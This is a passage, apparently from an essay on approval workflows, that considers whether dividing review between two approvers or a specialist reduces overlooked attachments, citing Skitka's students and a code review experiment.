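Neither source tests this division, and no published study seems to have compared it with sending everything to one person. Working in pairs didn't help Skitka's students, and two approvers might each assume that the other had looked at the attachment. Giving each approver one specific question, as in the code review experiment, might reduce that risk. A specialist who handled requests from a whole company would know little about most of the work behind them. A self-employed bookkeeper would have no specialist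 to ask unless her software provider or an outside service supplied one.
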